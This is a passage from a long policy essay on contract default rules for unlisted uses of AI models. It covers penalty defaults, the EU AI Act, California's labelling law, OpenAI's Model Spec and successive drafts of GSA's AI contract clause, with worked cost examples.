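Neither court interpreted "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", decided whether the Department could lawfully use AI for either, or assessed whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. They also did not rule on the "any lawful use" clause, because Anthropic challenged its exclusion, not the Department's choice of contract terms. Lin stressed that the Department is free to choose another supplier. She did not decide whether the government had unlawfully discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, which is a separate claim from retaliation.

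The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its judges, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026). When Lin ruled, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Winning in both courts would remove the label but would not oblige the Department to accept Anthropic's exclusions.

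## Default rules that could fill the gaps

Anthropic and the Department of Defense exchanged drafts for three months without agreeing on who would decide doubtful cases. Most developers and deployers never discuss the question, so the answer depends on the default rule that applies when their contract doesn't address it. Legislators and courts can supply such a rule, and a developer can write one into its standard terms. Training can also give a model habits that work much like a default rule.

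### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set out the best-known theory of default rules in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Lawyers had mostly assumed that a default should be majoritarian, meaning the term that most people in the parties' position would have chosen. Most parties then don't have to write the term themselves, and only the minority who want something else have to negotiate. American sales law takes this approach when a contract omits the price, and supplies a reasonable one.

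Ayres and Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default rule most parties would dislike. Such a rule, called a penalty default, disadvantages the better-informed party, which can escape it only by revealing what it knows. Their main example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A crankshaft broke at a flour mill in Gloucester, and the owners paid a carrier to take it to an engineering firm as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle for longer, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The court refused to award them because late delivery of a shaft would not normally stop a mill, and the owners had not made it clear to the carrier that it would stop theirs.

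Under this rule, a customer doesn't need to say anything unless their loss would be unusually large, in which case they have to tell the carrier, which can then charge more and take more care. If carriers had to pay for every loss, that customer would have no reason to tell the carrier, and the carrier would treat all its packages alike.

Another of their examples comes from sales law. Courts will supply a missing price but will not enforce a sales contract that omits the quantity. Refusing enforcement in effect sets the quantity at zero, which hardly any parties would want. But the parties can write down a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out later, and the rule gives them a reason to do it.

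Legal scholars still dispute how much of the law relies on penalty defaults. Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the usual examples have other explanations. Even if he is right about existing law, a legislature or a developer could adopt a penalty default on purpose.

Ayres and Gertner also warned that the informed party may stay silent because speaking would weaken its bargaining position. A miller who tells the only carrier in town how much he stands to lose may be charged a much higher price. A deployer with an unusual plan has the same reason not to disclose it.

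Only the deployer knows what it plans to do with an AI model, and only the developer knows how the model tends to fail. A rule that forbids unlisted uses pushes the deployer to describe its plan, while a rule that allows them pushes the developer to publish the model's limits. Courts also put pressure on the developer by reading unclear terms against their drafter.

Neither kind of default helps much with gaps that only divide money between the parties. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that no single price is the most efficient, so a court can't find the best term by asking what would make the parties better off together. He explores filling such gaps with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power, because that party would have won the point in negotiation. If a developer and a deployer had not settled who pays for extra monitoring,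 his approach would usually favour the developer, reproducing the terms developers already write. The approach would also be a poor way to decide whether a risky use should go ahead, because the people at risk took no part in the bargain.

### Three defaults for an unlisted use

Suppose a dairy farm wants a model to set the antibiotic dose in each cow's feed, and the developer's usage policy has no rule on animals. Three defaults are possible:

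- Allowed if lawful: the farm can start at once, and the developer may never hear of it. The "all lawful purposes" wording in the military contracts works like this.
- Forbidden until approved: the farm has to apply and wait for an answer. Anthropic's verification programmes for security researchers are similar, though they cover work its filters block rather than work its policy omits.
- Allowed after notice: the farm sends a description and may start after, say, ten days unless the developer objects.

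An approval rule and a notice rule give the developer the same information before the use starts. If the developer doesn't reply, the farm can't start under an approval rule but can under a notice rule. An overworked developer therefore blocks harmless projects under the first and lets dangerous ones through under the second.

The best default depends on the numbers. Suppose 100 deployers have accepted the same terms, and 5 of them have an unusual use. A notice costs 20, including the time the developer takes to read it. A developer that knows about an unusual use can supervise it and avoid an expected loss of 300, whoever would have borne that loss. Approval costs 70, which includes the 20 for describing the use and 50 for the review and the delay.

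Requiring notice is the best default because it has the lowest total cost. If unlisted uses are allowed without notice, the loss is 5 × 300 = 1,500. If the unusual deployers must give notice, they spend 5 × 20 = 100 and avoid the whole loss. Requiring approval also avoids the loss but costs 5 × 70 = 350.

Now suppose 60 of the 100 deployers have an unusual use, but supervision avoids a loss of only 10 each. Allowing the uses costs 60 × 10 = 600, while notice costs 60 × 20 = 1,200 and approval costs 4,200. The best default is then to allow anything lawful.

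| Default for an unlisted use | Total cost with 5 unusual uses, 300 avoidable in each | Total cost with 60 unusual uses, 10 avoidable in each |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed if lawful | 1,500 | 600 |
| Allowed after notice | 100 | 1,200 |
| Forbidden until approved | 350 | 4,200 |

The result changes because the avoidable loss falls below the cost of a notice, not because of the number of unusual deployers. If all 60 had an avoidable loss of 300, allowing the uses would cost 18,000, while notice would still cost 1,200.

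The number of unusual deployers does affect who should have to notify the developer. A developer could instead supervise everyone except those who declare that their use is ordinary. With 5 unusual deployers, the other 95 would spend 1,900 on declarations, while the unusual ones would spend 100 on notices. With 60 unusual deployers, the 40 ordinary ones would spend 800 on declarations, while the unusual ones would spend 1,200 on notices. The same reasoning supports the rule in *Hadley*, because it is cheaper for the few customers with unusual losses to disclose them than for everyone else to declare that their losses are normal.

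Approval is worth its extra cost when harm comes quickly. Suppose each of the 5 unusual uses would cause a further loss of 100 before the developer could act on a notice. Notice would then cost 5 × (20 + 100) = 600, while approval would still cost 350, so approval would be the better rule. Losses might come that quickly from a machine that could injure someone on its first day, but probably not from a tool that drafts letters.

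These totals assume that deployers obey the rule. A deployer that cares only about its own costs will give notice only if silence would cost it more. If giving notice costs 20 and the developer discovers one unreported use in ten, the penalty for silence has to exceed 200. If the developer discovers only one in a hundred, as it might on a cloud service where it can't see the traffic, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. A deployer that expects the developer to refuse needs an even stronger incentive to give notice.

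*Hadley* avoids this problem because nobody has to catch the silent miller, who loses his claim when he has to explain in court what happened. A notice rule for AI could work similarly if some benefit of the contract depended on notice. Anthropic already promises to defend business customers against intellectual property claims that arise from authorised use. A developer could offer the same protection for an unlisted use on the condition that the customer had described it beforehand. A deployer that had stayed silent would then reveal this when it asked for help. The rule wouldn't deter a deployer that never expects to make a claim.

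### When the purpose changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act allows most new uses of AI systems, with conditions on some. Anyone who turns a system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties that normally fall on the company that put it on the market, which the Act calls the provider. The Act reserves "deployer" for whoever uses the system. So a firm that builds a hiring product on somebody else's model is usually a provider under the Act, though writers on usage policies would call it a deployer.

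A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as described in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can't easily avoid that purpose by excluding hiring in its terms. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both. If a tool scores applicants for warehouse jobs, managers may predictably use the same scores to choose whom to dismiss, so the provider should consider that use even if its instructions mention only hiring.

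A use that nobody could have predicted falls outside both definitions. Article 25 covers some of these uses because it depends on what the user does, whether or not the provider foresaw it. If a recruitment agency buys a general-purpose chat assistant and starts using it to rank candidates, the agency becomes the provider, because hiring is one of the Act's high-risk areas and the new purpose makes the system high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

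The agency then has to manage the risks, write technical documentation, check that the system meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. In most high-risk areas the provider makes that check itself, so the agency doesn't need anyone's approval. Registration in effect notifies the authorities, but not the company that made the assistant.

Under the Act's 2024 text, the original maker stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider, including by sharing the necessary information and giving reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

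The exemption makes sense when the maker knows the system is unsuitable. A company whose assistant is bad at comparing CVs should be able to say so without having to help every customer who ignores the warning. But the maker doesn't have to give a reason, so a considered warning has the same legal effect as a disclaimer added out of habit. If helping a customer costs 30 and adding a disclaimer costs almost nothing, a maker with no objection to the use still has a reason to add one. The agency would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them. It might give up the project, or carry on and hope that nobody checks.

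A policy that sets conditions on high-risk uses probably doesn't count as a clear exclusion. Anthropic, for instance, allows Claude to make hiring recommendations if a qualified person reviews them, so the company would have trouble arguing that its policy excludes hiring.

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models, though open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into and the acceptable-use policies that apply. The Act doesn't prescribe what those policies must say or what happens to a use they omit. The recruitment agency may not benefit from this duty, because it bought a finished assistant rather than building on the model.

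Most of these rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the eight listed high-risk areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change the duties themselves. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the other new deadline. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the amendment as a simplification that keeps the main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mostly gained time. Until the new dates, the recruitment agency's position depends mainly on its contract and on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

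### California's compulsory licence term

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and produce images, video or audio. These systems must be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a company licenses its system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to keep that ability. If the company knows that a licensee has removed it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

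The labelling requirement is what Ayres and Gertner call an immutable rule, because the parties can't agree to drop it. They think such rules can be justified when they protect someone outside the contract or a party who can't protect itself. A person deceived by an unlabelled video has no say in the licence, so the two companies shouldn't be able to waive the label.

The rule covers one feature of the system and does not govern what the licensee may use it for. It would still apply in an unforeseen deployment if the system made images, video or audio. The dairy farm's model produces doses, so the rule would not affect it.

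In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) see the California law as an example of policymakers relying too much on private licences. They also doubt that many AI terms are enforceable, but the California rule partly avoids this problem because the statute itself requires the licensee to stop. However, revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy of the weights, and a company that got a relabelled copy from a stranger may never learn that a licence existed.

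Henderson and Lemley also quote a more ambitious proposal from a 2024 report on downloadable models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The report lists the option of having an agency review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. That would apply the "forbidden until approved" default to the licence text. It wouldn't solve the problem of unlisted uses, because the reviewers would read the licence before anyone had thought of those uses.

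### What a model does when its instructions run out

When the dairy farm's instructions don't cover a case, its model will still do something, whatever the law and the contract provide. If a cow has already had one antibiotic and the instructions don't mention combinations, the model may give the usual dose, skip the cow or ask the farmer. The model's trained tendency toward one of these actions works as a default rule.

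The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, where OpenAI publishes its intended defaults, describes five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody using the model can override them. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines. OpenAI leaves any power that the root rules don't take to the levels below, which resembles how residual rights work in a contract. A developer or user may direct the model as they like unless a higher rule prevents it.

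The levels also determine how a person can change a default. A person can override a user-level default only explicitly, but can override a guideline by implication. For example, the model may take a request to talk like a realistic pirate as permission to swear. Contract lawyers face a similar choice when they decide whether parties can override a default by their conduct or only in writing.

OpenAI's reason for including defaults is much like the majoritarian one, in that it believed they would help in many cases but not for every user. It thought a model could in theory work out some of the answers from broader principles, but that doing so each time was impractical and made the model's behaviour less predictable. For conflicts between two root rules, the 2025 version had a stricter default of doing nothing.

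OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to use their judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying true to what people intend and accepting their oversight. OpenAI reorganised the text around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also added defaults on supporting people's own choices and following relevant social norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued for something like the default on social norms when they suggested that machines would have to predict which actions the people around them would condemn.

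*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds the order of authority basically unchanged. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can. It should check with the person if it thinks they might not endorse the request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

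OpenAI wants its model to raise consequences a person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. This is meant to avoid two failures. A model that follows only the literal words is of little use "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own.

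The property company's manager told its agent only to recover the overdue rent and didn't mention the tenant's employer. Under the new Spec, if the agent expected her to regret an email to the employer, it should ask her before sending one. The question would work like a penalty default, because she would have to say what she wants before the agent went further. If she said yes, the agent might go ahead unless a higher rule forbade it, and the tenant would have no part in the exchange.

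The model's default behavior also doesn't determine what the contract allows. OpenAI publishes its usage policies separately from the Spec, as expectations for how people use its products. An agent might carry out a task that the policies forbid, or refuse one that they allow. A deployer with an unlisted use could easily take the model's cooperation as permission, but would have a weak argument if the developer later disagreed.

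### How consistently models apply these rules

A default is useful for planning only if the model applies it in roughly the same way each time. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and advises teams to check the behaviour in use. OpenAI made the same admission a year earlier.

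The other difficulty is that the Spec has more than one reasonable reading. In August 2025, OpenAI reported using a reasoning model to rank answers by how well they fitted the Spec. It warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the results would depend partly on which model did the ranking. It gave the example of an instruction to generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, which could be read in ways that produce different rankings.

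The most direct evidence comes from Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated a large set of requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values. They gave these to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how far the answers favoured one value or the other. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

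Disagreement between models was also a sign of problems in the text. Where OpenAI's own models disagreed sharply with one another, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break OpenAI's Spec frequently. The researchers then asked three strong models to judge whether particular answers complied with the Spec, and the three agreed only moderately. Some disagreements came from contradictory principles and others from ambiguous wording. So a model can break a specification because it was badly trained, but also because careful readers of the text would disagree about what complies.

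These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. They also used models and a Spec from 2025 and tested only conflicts between values, which are just one way instructions can fail to cover a case. The farm's question about combining antibiotics involves a missing fact more than a clash of values. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the October 2026 Spec.

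The new version may not make the hard cases clearer. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI has also moved some way from rules toward standards by asking for judgment where it used to give detail. More capable models may use that freedom well, but deployers will find their behavior harder to predict.

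### Displacing a default with boilerplate

A developer that writes the contract can remove most defaults with one sentence. If the law allowed every unlisted use, developers could require written approval for those uses in the contract, and if the law required approval, they could grant it to everyone in advance. The AI Act is an unusually clear example because it exempts makers from the duty to help if they rule out high-risk use.

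Deployers could do the same to a notice rule. A law firm might give all its clients a form stating that they "may use the service for any purpose connected with their business". The form would cost almost nothing but give the developer no useful information. A real notice costs 20 in the worked example, but it provides the information that makes supervision possible.

In later work, Ayres drew attention to what he calls altering rules, which determine what the parties must do to depart from a default. A legislature or a developer could decide that a notice counts only if it identifies what the model will control, who could be hurt and who can stop it. Someone at the company would have to fill in those facts, because a standard form can't supply them. But stricter requirements make each notice more expensive, and the rule would do more harm than good if a notice cost more than the loss it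 avoided.

### One rule for very different uses

Another objection is that no single default can suit a warehouse robot, a hiring tool and a dairy farm. In *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, Schwartz and Scott observe that courts developed only a few default rules for commercial contracts over several centuries. The rules that lasted work in almost any context, so parties in very different trades can accept them. To award market damages, for instance, a court needs to know only the contract price and the market price.

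A notice rule is the easiest of the three to apply in any setting, because a judge needs to find out only whether the deployer sent the notice. Deciding whether an unlisted AI use should go ahead takes far more information, including how reliable the model is at the task and who might be hurt. But a notice rule isn't equally worthwhile in every setting. Suppose both groups from the worked example use the same service, so that 5 uses have an avoidable loss of 300 each and 60 have one of 10 each. Allowing all of them without notice costs 2,100, and requiring notice for all of them costs 1,300. Requiring notice for only the 5 dangerous uses costs 700, which is 100 for the notices plus 600 in losses from the other uses.

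To get the lower figure, someone has to sort the uses without knowing them in advance. A simple test could do some of the sorting, such as whether the model acts on money or machinery without a person approving each step. Anthropic's rules for physical machines already start from a similar test. The simple test would put the dairy farm in the notice group, which seems right, but it would also put an agent that reorders office paper there. For finer sorting, someone would have to write separate terms for each sector.

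Some gaps may not suit any default. Parties occasionally leave a point open because they can't agree on it and would rather have an incomplete deal than none. A rule that fills the gap then gives one side what it failed to win in negotiation. If Anthropic and the Department had signed a contract that didn't mention autonomous weapons, either an "allowed if lawful" rule or a "forbidden until approved" rule would have settled their dispute in one side's favor.

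### Bad defaults can last

Nyarko found that drafters did not respond to differences in the default rules on where to sue, and he concluded that defaults have a much greater effect than the Coase theorem assumes. Economists often cite the theorem to argue that defaults hardly matter, because the parties will replace a bad default with a better term if bargaining costs nothing. The parties he studied were companies with lawyers and large contracts. A small deployer that accepts a developer's terms online is even less likely to negotiate a better one.

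A default rule would apply to thousands of deployers who will never read their contract, whether the rule is good or bad. That reach is the main reason to put effort into choosing one. If a legislature made notice the default for every use because the early cases resembled the 5 dangerous uses, but most later cases resembled the 60 minor ones, deployers would keep sending notices that cost more than they saved.

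How long a bad default rule lasts would depend on who can correct it. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If its rule on changed purposes works badly, the legislature will have to amend a text it finished before most of the deployments it governs existed. Developers can change their own defaults much faster, but deployers may not notice. In the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the move, but reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because users could already do much the same. On paper, users can now explicitly switch off a precaution that they previously could not, and a company that relied on it to restrain its own staff would have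 learned of the change from one line in a changelog.

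## Tailored and regularly revised terms

A default rule applies equally to a dairy farm's dosing system and an agent that reorders office paper. Tailored terms can differ for each, but someone has to write them and revise them when the uses change. Developers and large buyers do this in several ways. The best-documented case is a contract clause that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, rewrote twice in 2026 after suppliers objected.

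### Ways to tailor terms

Anthropic's high-risk requirements call for human review and disclosure in named uses. The 2026 version exempts some cases where review would do little good. For example, an insurer can skip review of claims paid in full, where the law allows it. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, each review takes ten minutes, and Claude recommends paying 700 of the claims in full. Reviewing every claim would take about 167 hours a day, while reviewing only the other 300 would take 50.

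The dairy farm would probably have no extra duties under this list, even though antibiotic residues in milk can harm people.

A developer can also change the terms for a single customer, as Anthropic did for the Department of Defense before their dispute. Negotiation suits unusual uses because the customer has to describe its plan, and the developer can ask questions that aren't on any standard form. But negotiation takes staff time regardless of the customer's size, so it is rarely worthwhile for small customers.

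Access tiers, such as Anthropic's verification programmes for security researchers and life scientists, vet users rather than what they do with the model. Approval is a weak guide to what a person does next, and applicants without an employer or a publication record have less evidence to offer.

A licence generator lets a developer choose clauses from a menu and produces the finished licence. The group behind the Responsible AI Licences has offered one, and McDuff and colleagues called this approach "standardized customization". It would also help with merged models, because if the licences of two parent models used clauses from the same menu, a program could combine their restrictions by listing every clause that appears in either licence. With freely written licences, somebody has to work out whether two differently worded bans on surveillance mean the same thing. However, a generator repeats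 its mistakes in every licence it produces.

A policy in machine-readable form goes further, because software can apply it to each request. IBM's Granite Guardian, a model that checks the inputs and outputs of other models, has built-in categories such as harmful content and attempts to get around safeguards. Recent versions also accept criteria that the deployer writes. The property company in the earlier example could add the criterion "the message is addressed to the tenant's employer" and block any email that met it, starting with the next one and without a 30-day notice period.

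Software teams can also test such a rule on stored cases before using it, which is much harder with a contract clause. But the company would then have two versions of its policy, one for people and one for the checker, and they could diverge. If the contract forbids harassment but the checker only looks for threats and letters to employers, a deployer may come to treat whatever passes the checker as allowed.

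### Three versions of one federal clause

On 6 March 2026 GSA released "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", draft text it planned to add to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy commercial products. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA used the comment process for routine contract updates instead of formal rulemaking, which left suppliers little time to respond. GSA later extended the comment deadline by two weeks, to 3 April.

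The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the "discretionary policies" of the supplier or the model's developer. This would have overridden most of a developer's usage policy, since banning a lawful use is the developer's choice.

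GSA said its ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request, but could have left in place a refusal that the developer had trained into the model. The same policy could be void or effective depending on how the developer had enforced it. Another paragraph required suppliers to report any change that weakened the system's safety guardrails, even though the ban prohibited some of those guardrails.

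GSA published a new draft on 17 June. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA explained that it was asking for comment again before acting because the subject was complex. The new draft dropped the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the licence now covered only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract, and the commercially available features needed for that work.

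The June draft also tailored the duties to four roles in the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause, so a company that both adapted a model and delivered the product would have had to follow two.

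GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, an exception to its own regulations that it can adopt before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the text took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested. It drops the four roles and passes the duties to subcontractors that handle government data, which includes what officials type into the system and what the system produces.

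| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The contract is for AI capabilities | A large language model processes government data, unless it is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase | The government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Who else must comply | Any company that provides the AI system | Suppliers in four roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
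| Accuracy of answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles on truth and neutrality | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | No more than 25% of the affected order |
| When the government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
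| If commercial terms conflict | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

GSA's final clause is broader than its June draft in one respect and narrower in another. The draft excluded word processors with built-in AI, while the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which AI is a material feature. The draft could have applied to a consultant who used a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency. The final clause excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports these changes and notes that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

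The final clause is also "self-deleting", meaning that it stays in the contract but has no effect if its conditions aren't met. An officer can therefore put the same text into many contracts without working out where it applies, leaving each contractor to decide. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that officers would insert the clause as a precaution, and had asked GSA to require a documented decision each time.

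### What the comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Several changes in the final text closely match requests from suppliers and academics, though GSA has not said which comment led to which change.

- The June draft required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours. The Coalition, a trade association of firms that sell to the government, objected that this included trivial paperwork errors. Contractors now have to report only material violations.
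- Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed a test for information about how the government uses AI. Would the record exist without government use, does it reveal how the government works, and could someone draw that conclusion from many records together? The final definition of "government usage context" asks nearly the same questions.
- Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA replaced the four roles with a test based on data.
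- Contractors said that no language model could meet an absolute duty to be truthful. GSA changed the duty to "reasonable efforts".
- The earlier protection for a contractor's own data covered only what it had before the contract. It now also covers what the contractor develops independently.

The Coalition also found a rule that contradicted itself in some settings. The June draft required contractors to keep their staff from viewing government data, including the model's answers. That makes sense for a company that runs servers, but a consulting firm can't advise an agency on answers its consultants may not read. The Coalition also asked whether a provider could still have people review traffic for abuse. The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, support, security and similar services see government data to the extent the work requires. Checking whether an agency is breaking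 the developer's usage policy does not clearly count as one of those services.

GSA also accepted only part of what critics wanted on ideology. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The June draft turned these into firm duties, but GSA has since removed most of that language. The headline of Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, comes from Tillipman's reaction. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant, and that officials could use it to reject content they disliked.

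Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Microsoft and Nvidia among those that still had major objections to the June draft.

The Coalition had asked GSA to let the clause override commercial terms only on the security and confidentiality of government data. The final clause still overrides any conflicting policy, terms of service or online agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

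### When two texts conflict

An order-of-precedence clause determines which document prevails when two conflict. Whether they conflict depends on how much each one covers.

Suppose an immigration office buys an assistant built on Claude to rank applications by how likely they are to succeed. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review recommendations about someone's immigration status. The March draft would have given the office the right to any lawful use and barred the system from refusing on policy grounds. If the law allowed the office to reject the lowest-ranked applications automatically, it could have done so without the review Anthropic requires.

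The outcome would probably have been different under the June draft. The licence covered the contracted work of ranking applications, which the office could do while still having a person review each recommendation. Since the office could follow both texts, a court might well find no conflict and leave Anthropic's rule in place. The texts would conflict only if the order itself called for automatic rejection, and then the order would prevail because the description of what the government is buying ranks above the supplier's commercial terms.

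So the narrower licence protected usage policies more than any change to the precedence rule could have. It also left the most important decision to the official who describes the work in each order, and that official may never have read the developer's policy.

### Small firms between two standard forms

The precedence rule binds only the government and its contractor. Anthropic, the developer, may not have signed a contract with the government and can still suspend the contractor's account under its own terms. The contractor would then owe the immigration office a service it could no longer provide.

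Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a firm in this position under the March draft. A company with 200 employees sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. It is responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, yet it got access to the model by clicking through terms that it can't negotiate. Other people wrote both the clause and the provider's terms, and the company had no part in choosing either.

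When an agency placed an order under the March draft, it and the supplier could revise the paragraphs on the licence, data, privacy, portability and notices of change, but not those on precedence, responsibility for providers, American-made AI or neutrality. The law firm Bradley (2026) urged suppliers to negotiate before they accepted the amendment to their contracts, and warned that a company that accepted without analysis had probably lost its chance. A large supplier with its own contract lawyers could analyse and negotiate the terms more easily than the 200-person firm.

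GSA removed this flexibility in June, along with the terms that suppliers most wanted to change. Any adjustment then needed the contracting officer's written permission. This was probably a good trade for the smaller firm, because a better standard text helps every supplier, including those that can't afford to negotiate.

Flow-downs don't solve the problem either. Crowell & Moring advised contractors to check whether their agreements with AI companies allowed them to pass the new duties on. Pullin and colleagues added that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour, so that a contractor would not be liable when a model provider refused to change its standard terms. GSA softened the duty instead. The contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and must document them, but it remains responsible for carrying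 out the clause.

PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June flow-downs unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that published its weights two years ago may have no relationship with the contractor that now uses them. The data-based test mostly solves this problem, since a developer that never receives government data is not a subcontractor under the new definition. GSA also exempted fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, from the flow-down of rules about foreign control, but it did not exempt open-weight models.

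### What the data test leaves out

GSA's most finely tailored design, which used four roles, lasted little more than three months. Suppliers found it hard to use because a company's role could change from one product to the next. GSA replaced the roles with a single test, whether a company handles government data, which is easier to establish. The test also makes sense for a chatbot, an agent or a robot, so the clause should stay useful longer than a list of products would.

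But the clause deals mainly with data. If a robot in a federal warehouse knocks someone over, the government data may be safe. The clause lets the government suspend the system and requires some means of oversight, but it has no equivalent of Anthropic's rules on speed limits and emergency stops. A test can be robust because it covers only one hazard, but the agency then needs other text to cover the other hazards.

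The clause also protects the buyer, but it gives no rights to an applicant whom the immigration office rejects. The developer's review requirement may be the only contract term written with her in mind, and it ranks lower under the precedence rule.

### How often to revise

Terms that fit today's uses will not fit all of next year's. How often a developer should rewrite them depends on how much money and effort a revision takes and how quickly new uses appear.

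Suppose one revision costs *R*, *n* new uses arrive each month, each use that the text doesn't yet cover causes a loss of *h* per month, and revisions happen every *T* months. A new use waits *T*/2 months on average before a revision covers it. The total cost per month is therefore *R*/*T* + *nhT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*nh*).

Suppose each revision costs the developer 62 for drafting, new filters and staff training, and costs its 1,000 customers a total of 10 to read, so that *R* is 72. If one new use arrives each month and causes a monthly loss of 1 until the text covers it, the best interval between revisions is √144, or 12 months. If four arrive each month, it is 6 months. New uses must arrive four times as fast to justify revising twice as often, because each revision still costs 72.

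A developer that considers only its own costs will wait longer to revise its terms. If it ignores the reading time and bears a tenth of the losses, its best interval between revisions in the first case is √(2 × 62 / 0.1), or about 35 months. This delay is another form of the drafter's problem described in the bond and merger research.

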